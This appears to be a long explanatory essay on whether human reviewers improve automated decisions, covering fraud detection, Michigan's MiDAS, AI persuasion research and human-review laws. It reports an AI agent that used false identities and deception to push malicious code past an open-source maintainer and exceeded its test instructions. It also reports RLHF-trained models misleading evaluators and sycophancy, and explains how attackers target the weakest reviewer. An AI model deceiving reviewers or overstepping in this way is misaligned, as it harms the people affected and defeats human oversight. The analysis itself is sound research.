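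The analysts' accuracy was 82.2%, so they made more errors than if they had approved every order, which would have been right 85% of the time. But a retailer loses more from missing a fraud than from rejecting a genuine customer, who may pay another way or come back later. Amarasinghe and colleagues' figures imply that a missed fraud costs about 3.75 times as much as rejecting a genuine order of the same value.

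On those figures, analysts who saw the score lost 8.9% of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in, counting customers' likely future purchases. If fraudulent and genuine orders are worth about the same on average, approving everything would have lost about 13%, and rejecting everything 20%. The analysts therefore lost about a third less than approving everything would have, not counting their wages. Neither experiment tested the model deciding these orders alone, so we don't know whether a single cutoff score would have done as well for less money.

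The analysts also had limited opportunities to do harm. They mostly judged orders the model could not settle, so a careless analyst could not undo most of its clearest rejections. And they were reviewing old orders from 2019, placed by people who could not phone them with a story about a lost card.

### Michigan's fraud computer

Staff who can overrule a machine may be a risk, but removing them can also do serious harm, as it did in Michigan's unemployment benefits system. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud by claimants and set penalties. In many cases, the agency accused people of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state could demand a penalty of four times the disputed sum, and it seized tax refunds and part of people's wages.

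The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) later reviewed its findings in two groups, which it describes as cases that the computer had decided alone and cases that the computer had identified but that "had some level of staff involvement".

| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 22,427 | About 28,000 |
| Reviewed by May 2017 | All | About half |
| Wrong or reversed | 93% | About 44% |

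The 93% comes from a state review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the 44% comes from the Associated Press (2017). By these figures, the agency had wrongly accused people in nearly 21,000 cases handled without staff and in about 6,000 of the reviewed cases handled with staff. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

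Almost any reviewer would have helped, because 93% of the machine's accusations were wrong. At that error rate, the break-even formula requires c/w to be only about 0.075, so a reviewer could have been 13 times as likely to overturn a correct accusation as a wrong one and still reduced errors. An employee who dismissed every accusation unread would have cut the error rate from 93% to 7%.

The figures don't support attributing the gap between 93% and 44% to human involvement. Suppose the two groups had started out alike, with 93 wrong accusations in every 100. To reduce the share of wrong accusations to 44% while keeping all seven correct ones, staff would have had to dismiss about 87 of the wrong ones, leaving about 13 of the original 100. The 28,000 findings that remained would then have come from well over 200,000 accusations, but MiDAS flagged only 53,633 cases in the whole period, according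 to Michigan Public.

The two groups must therefore have differed from the start. For example, staff may have become involved mainly when the evidence was better or when the accused person had replied to the agency. Staff probably did prevent some errors, but we can't tell from the reviews how many. The 44% is also provisional, since the agency had yet to review the other half of the group. And it may have reversed some findings for lack of proof rather than because the person was innocent.

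So many wrong accusations may have survived because "some level of staff involvement" could mean a proper investigation or a few clicks. Employees may also have relied on the same faulty data as the computer. Officials would not say whether something had gone wrong when the agency moved records from its 30-year-old mainframe, but appeal decisions and internal documents pointed to problems with the data, according to Government Technology.

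Even accurate records could mislead a reviewer. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose employer paid her every two weeks for a part-time job. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the numbers didn't match, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. No employee reviewed her case, but one who saw only the two sets of figures would have found the same mismatch, and would have had to ask Martin or her employer to learn that it was innocent.

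The agency often made such conversations difficult. Martin did not learn the details of the accusation until the end. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17 (2016). A person who doesn't know what they are accused of can't supply the fact that would clear them, and a reviewer who never hears from them has little more information than the machine.

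Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now leaves them to trained staff. A later state law also requires a person to verify a case before the agency treats it as fraud. An employee who can withdraw an accusation protects people in Martin's position, but Clorox's attacker allegedly got in through an employee who could reset passwords. Both employees can reverse a machine's decision, but most of the people MiDAS accused were innocent, while the caller shut out by Clorox's login system was a criminal.

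### The weakest reviewer

Experiments with fraud analysts measure reviewers' average performance, which is the right measure if cases reach reviewers more or less at random, but an attacker can choose which reviewers to target. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said criminals had approached the company's overseas agents looking for "someone who would accept a bribe", according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker* (2025). If 1% of agents would take a bribe, and each decides independently, an attacker who approaches 100 agents has a 63% chance of finding at least one who will.

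A bribe can also be small. The agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency. The criminals demanded a ransom 4,000 times that. Better pay would presumably make bribery more expensive, but attackers with so much to gain could still offer far more than most support staff earn anywhere.

An attacker's choice of reviewer matters most when reviewers can release what a machine has blocked. Suppose the machine blocks 99% of attacks, and 20 reviewers can release blocked ones. Nineteen of them would each release 1% of the blocked attacks they see, and the other would release half.

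| How attacks reach the team | Share of attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Machine alone, with no releases | 1% |
| At random, one attempt each | 4.4% |
| Always to the weakest member | 50.5% |

On average, the team would release only about 3.5% of blocked attacks, so it would look fairly safe in a test that assigned cases at random. But attackers who found the weak member would get through about half the time. Attackers who couldn't tell which member was weak could keep calling, and if they reached a random member each time, they would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 20 calls. An AI agent could also keep trying, by rewording a request that a reviewer had refused.

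If the team could only veto, an attacker would gain very little by finding its weakest member, because even if that person stopped nothing, the attacker would still have to get past the machine.

Attackers can also choose the kind of case that reviewers handle worst. Suppose analysts catch 80% of orders that use stolen cards and 20% of those that use hijacked customer accounts. If the two are equally common, the analysts catch half of the fraud. Once criminals learn this and use only hijacked accounts, the catch rate falls to 20%, even though the analysts are as careful as before. Amarasinghe and colleagues list a similar effect among the costs of missed fraud, since criminals who discover that a retailer's checks are lax will defraud it more.

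Automatic checks have weak points too, and an attacker who finds one may be able to use it thousands of times before anyone notices. However, a company can fix a software fault everywhere at once, which it can't do with its employees' judgement. Human reviewers have the advantage that they can report a suspicious approach as well as refuse it, so each attempt to find the weakest reviewer carries some risk of discovery.

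Suppose that a share p of agents would accept a bribe, that those who refuse report the offer with probability q, and that the first report ends the attack. An attacker who keeps approaching new agents succeeds before anyone reports it with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)q)

If 1% of agents would accept an attacker's offer and nobody reports it, the attacker will eventually succeed, given enough agents. If one in ten of those who refuse reports the offer, the attacker's chance falls to about 9%, and if half of them do, to about 2%. A company can't learn either the acceptance rate or the reporting rate from how accurately its agents handle ordinary cases.

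## Can a persuasive AI win its reviewers over?

The criminals who fooled Arup's employee were people, but an AI system that needs someone's approval may also influence that person. Training can teach it to produce whatever people approve of, even if nobody intends this and the AI has no plan to mislead. It can also change a reviewer's mind by argument, or deceive the reviewer, for instance by pretending to be someone else. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes the last two. Persuading people means giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulating them means bypassing their judgement through deception. The distinction is less clear when an argument rests on claims that a reviewer has no time to check.

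### Learning what raters like

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point.

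The raters are reviewers whose judgement affects every later answer. If they always recognised the correct answer, the model would learn to be correct. But they are often in a hurry, and may prefer an answer because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with them. Training then rewards the model as much for looking right as for being right, and looking right may be easier.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias among raters can grow. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it with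 probability q. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, the standard way of turning choices into rewards gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q/(1 − q))^β

If the model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, and raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time, training would raise its agreement rate to about 41% with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with β at 10 would reduce the rate to about 3%. Training amplifies the raters' bias in either direction, but has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured one kind of answer, and that this shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

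### Do trained models fool their evaluators?

An early experiment seemed to show that RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from small language models before and after RLHF. One group had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and could read the model's argument for it. Another group, students who could program in Python, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

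| Task, and what training rewarded | Rise in approvals (percentage points) | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: what people thought of similar arguments | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading: what chatbot users preferred | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approvals rose although the models had barely become more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise. The programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones often passed the few tests evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model stuck to one answer and backed it with selective quotations or invented statistics, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through.

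The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing simple tests. It isn't surprising that the model then convinced people who relied on such tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They think these bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

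Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The bugs they describe are in the training, so the experiment may still show how badly people judge a model that has learned to make its answers look right. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model or lowers catch rates by around 20 points.

### The update that users liked

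A widely used product provides better evidence of the incentive at work. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a new source of reward. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

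Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, let a small number of users try the model, and asked experts to spend time with it. The evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The users seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

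OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether to release it. Errors in the training signal and the release test were therefore correlated, because a model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether they are pleased. The experts' judgement was more independent, and they did notice that something seemed off. The episode is therefore evidence for giving expert reviewers some power to stop a release, as well as against relying on users' ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the metrics are good. It did not report how often its testers have similar concerns about models that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good updates this might delay.

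Challenging an AI's answer, a common way of checking it, is also less reliable when the AI is too agreeable. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking models "Are you sure?" changed their answers in 4% to 11% of cases, although the question gave them no new information. If a reviewer challenges a correct answer and the AI backs down, the reviewer may conclude that the doubt was justified, because giving in looks the same as correcting a real mistake. The false override rate could then rise because the AI is too easily persuaded rather than too persuasive.

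### Against champion debaters

Ratings reward whatever works on raters in general, but in a conversation an AI can also respond to one person's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well leading models and skilled people do this. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

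The human opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
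|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

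The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

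The more claims an AI makes, the more easily a reviewer can miss a false one, even if none of the claims is especially persuasive. Suppose an AI's case for an action depends on one false claim, and the reviewer has time to check five claims chosen at random. The reviewer has a 42% chance of checking the false claim if there are 12 claims, but only a 14% chance if there are 37. An experienced reviewer would choose better than at random, but would still have more claims to choose from.

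Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not help much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them in advance did not detectably weaken the effect. Removing its facts and counterarguments did weaken it. These people were presumably moving towards the truth, so it was good that they were open to persuasion. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could also raise belief in a conspiracy theory among people who were unsure about it. Participants misled by the AI reported more trust in AI than those who had heard it argue for the truth. Later corrections undid the damage, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

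### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Outside such arranged conversations, AI seems to have much less influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The chatbot covertly argued against one group's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. For another group, it behaved normally until a single conversation at the end, when it openly tried to change their minds. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

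Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over into the real world.

This is less reassuring about reviewers than about voters. Most people can ignore a chatbot's views on economic policy, but a reviewer's job is to read the AI's case for its proposed action, so reviewers are more like the people in the open conversation. Persuasion fades over time, but that doesn't protect reviewers much. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter may have returned to their old opinion by election day, but an approval takes effect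 at once, and a reviewer who later has second thoughts can't recover data that an agent has already deleted.

### Arguing for a wrong answer

Political opinions have no answer key, so these experiments can't show whether people resist arguments for claims they could have recognised as false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an AI and could change their answers. The AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group.

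| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded when participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded when they did not | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon became wary of an unreliable AI. Those who got no such feedback were about as easily persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. Many reviewers are closer to the second group because they get feedback late or never. A moderator may never learn whether a removed post was harmless, and a programmer may approve a flaw that stays hidden for months.

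Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage. True claims did better only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. However, Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. Students in a pretest got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants knew little that could help them resist the AI's arguments, and they could not look anything up.

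In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more chance to check the AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into.

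After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting them all without any research. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, but the research had some value because their confidence grew more when the AI was right. Many wrote that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and took this as support, which is weak evidence from someone who doesn't know where to look for a contradiction. Experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

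GPT-4 gave its answer and reasons without trying to persuade anyone, and people convinced themselves by searching for confirmation, so these results are closer to over-reliance than to persuasion. An AI that tried to win approval could presumably get it more often by citing sources that are easy to find and appear to support its answer. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the effect may not carry over to judges who know the subject. A surgeon, for example, would have known where to look for a mistake about surgery.

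### The agent that invented people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has documented an AI agent trying to get a real person's approval by deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to.

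Such projects have maintainers, who are volunteers or employees and decide which changes to accept. The agent researched them, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

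The false identities weaken one of the usual defences against a mistaken reviewer, asking for a second opinion. Several people who support a change look independent, but if one agent controls them all, their opinions are perfectly correlated and ten are no more informative than one. A rule that two people must approve a change protects a project only if the project knows who those people are.

The conditions were unusual. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, though some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have solved it by those means. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood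 that they were dealing with real people. In 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Experts disagree about what to conclude. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worried more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, took the agents' behaviour more seriously because agents from several developers have now chosen methods that nobody authorised, even though the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this. The agent's understanding made little difference to the maintainer, who faced false identities and malicious code either way.

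The refusal is a clear success for human review. It happened where review is supposed to work best, with a person who knew the project, could examine the proposed code and could say no. But it was only one refusal, and a maintainer who caught just one such attempt in ten would still have produced this result one time in ten. AISI itself warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and detected the activity only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. Refusing one agent also may not end the attempt, since another agent in the test left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

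### From an opinion to an approval

The persuasion experiments don't show that an AI can talk a trained reviewer into anything. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale changes a decision only for people who were already near the dividing line. Hackenburg and colleagues do report that 48% of those who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. But the participants were giving opinions in a paid survey, and changing their minds had no consequences for them. A maintainer who approves malicious code may have to explain it to everyone who uses the project.

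Reviewers can also check things for themselves. A programmer can run the code and an accountant can phone the supplier, whereas no test will settle whether a policy is a good idea. Knowledge seems to help too, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). But the AI was still ahead, and being able to check doesn't help much if a reviewer has ten seconds per case or doesn't know what to look for. None of these experiments tested a persuasive AI on trained reviewers who had the time and means to verify its claims, so any estimate of the risk to such reviewers is a guess.

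The effect of persuasion also depends on what the reviewer would otherwise have done, and being persuaded by an AI that is nearly always right often reduces errors. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. Suppose the AI's arguments make this person drop half of all objections, right and wrong alike. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, the number of remaining errors rises from 680 to 840. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the number falls from 248 to 174, because the reviewer spoils fewer correct answers.

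The danger is greater if the AI argues harder when it is wrong, as a deceptive AI might. If this reviewer dropped half of the justified objections but none of the mistaken ones, review would increase the number of errors whenever the AI was wrong in less than 7.4% of cases, instead of 3.8%.

A persuasive AI agent can do more damage when reviewers can release blocked actions than when they can only veto. In the earlier example, a machine passed 1% of attacks, and staff who released 10% of the blocked ones raised the total to 10.9%. If the agent's arguments made them release 30%, the total would be 30.7%. If staff could only veto, the total would stay at 1% even if the agent persuaded them to veto nothing.

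## Why require human review at all?

Experiments usually measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce. Lawmakers tend to require human review for reasons other than accuracy. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that they appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that a reviewer protects either. If those reasons are good, review might be worth having even where it makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

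### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but someone who consents can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

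A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software decides. European regulators have said that this "token gesture" doesn't count, as Green notes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

Britain has since loosened its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. These include the right to contest a significant automated decision and to ask for a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but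 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Under both laws, a careless reviewer can leave people worse off than no reviewer. Someone who receives a fully automated refusal can generally ask for a person to look at it. But if an employee has already clicked "confirm" on the refusal, the organisation can argue that this was meaningful involvement and that the right doesn't apply, so the applicant can end up without a proper review.

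Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 requires two people to check some biometric identifications, but it does not otherwise require anyone to approve each output, so monitoring could satisfy it in some settings. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law came into force six days earlier. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope says the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

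The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets people ask for "meaningful human review" if an automated system materially influenced a decision to deny them a job, a loan, insurance or another important service. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. However, companies only have to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also excludes fraud prevention, so it might not cover a system like MiDAS, Michigan's benefit-fraud system. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

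Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that the rules presume a score influenced a hiring decision if the person deciding saw it. An employer can rebut this presumption and avoid the law's duties only with evidence that the person independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds per claim, would not have met the time requirement. If a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist". This keeps the system from influencing the reviewer a second time, but it also rules out using a different AI to look for mistakes. The rules also specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing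 and Debt Collection* (2026). As of early December, a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Employers in Colorado can also show that their reviewers are independent by citing a decision that went against the system's output. Green describes similar European and British guidance, which warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat the decisions as solely automated. Disagreement is reasonable as one piece of evidence of independence, but it is dangerous to make it a target. Suppose a regulator expected reviewers to overturn 5% of the decisions of a system that is wrong 1% of the time. In 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, even a reviewer who recognised every error would have to reverse 400 right answers along with the 100 wrong ones, and the error rate would rise from 1% to 4%.

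California's privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover software that makes significant decisions without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result.

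The other is a health insurance law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. It allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances and the recommendation of whoever requested the care. Insurers may still let software approve care without a clinician, so the law requires a person only where a mistake would hurt the patient. But it sets no minimum time for the review, and a hurried review would be hard to detect from the outcome alone.

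### Five arguments for a reviewer

At least five arguments support laws like these, and they require different things of the person doing the reviewing.

| Argument | What the person must be able to do | If review lowers average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by a decision are owed a human hearing | Listen, and change the decision | Survives for people who want a hearing |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Control how it comes out | Survives, but may point to a manager instead of a reviewer |
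| People see facts that the system lacks | Obtain the facts and weigh them well | Fails as a general rule, but may hold for some kinds of case |
| One machine error can repeat across thousands of cases | Notice a pattern and report it | Survives, but supports checking a sample |
| Someone must keep the power to stop the system | Switch it off and do the work another way | Survives, but does not require a check on every case |

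### A person who will listen

A borrower who missed three payments while caring for a dying parent may want to explain this to somebody who can understand why it matters. Software that counts missed payments can't consider the explanation. A human reviewer can listen and give an answer, even if the lender still refuses the loan. Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising.

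On the dignity view, a human hearing has value in itself, so it can be worth some loss of accuracy. But when a tired official wrongly refuses a borrower, the borrower gains little from the official being human. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people might do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Some applicants would surely choose the more accurate process if they could. The argument from dignity therefore supports a claim to a human hearing, but it doesn't justify imposing human review on those who don't want it.

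Reviewing decisions only on request can also do less damage to accuracy than reviewing all of them. Suppose a machine refuses 2,000 loans, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals but also overturns 2% of the right ones. Reviewing every refusal would correct 50 errors and introduce 38, a net reduction of 12. If half of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review but only 10% of the others do, the reviewer sees 240 cases, corrects 25 errors and introduces about four. That is a net reduction of about 21, with roughly an eighth of the work. Errors make up a larger share of the reviewed cases because wrongly refused applicants are more likely to ask.

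The result is worse for people the machine wrongly refused, since 75 of them stay refused, compared with 50 if the reviewer checks everyone. Green objects that a right to ask for human intervention puts the burden on people after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A hearing also does little for someone who doesn't know what to contest. Colorado's law addresses this by making companies explain an adverse decision, and the system's part in it, within 30 days.

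### Who takes the blame

A citizen can't sue software or vote it out of office, so requiring a person to make the final decision seems to ensure that somebody will answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish shows how this can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

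In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, since police said a television show had been streaming on the driver's phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, including how it supervised its drivers. Uber had given the driver the job of watching a machine that rarely needs help, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do well.

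Green describes a similar division of blame in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false match from a face recognition system. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their investigation sloppy. The investigation was sloppy, but the chief was responsible for using a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Even if officers rejected 90% of the false matches and kept all the true ones, they would confirm about ten false matches and four true ones out of every 100 proposed, so around 71% of the matches they confirmed would still be wrong.

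It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. An executive who chooses the system, sets its threshold and decides how many cases each reviewer must clear often has more control over the errors than the reviewer does. Someone should be accountable even if human review makes decisions less accurate, but that could be the executive, who doesn't need to look at individual cases. Unlike the executive, a reviewer can explain a particular decision to the person it affects, provided they had reasons for it.

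### What the call workers knew

The best evidence that reviewers can use facts a system lacks comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers' decisions had changed when the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. They also had the caller's account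 and the family's records, which may have shown them that a score didn't fit.

Workers departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, so c/w in the break-even formula was greater than 1. That alone isn't enough to reduce errors if most of the scores are right. The study therefore shows that workers could tell some wrong scores from right ones, but it doesn't by itself show that they made fewer mistakes than a properly working tool would have made alone. Even a correct score was only a prediction, and following it could still lead to the wrong decision about a family.

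Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions with the same tool. If the county had followed the scores alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

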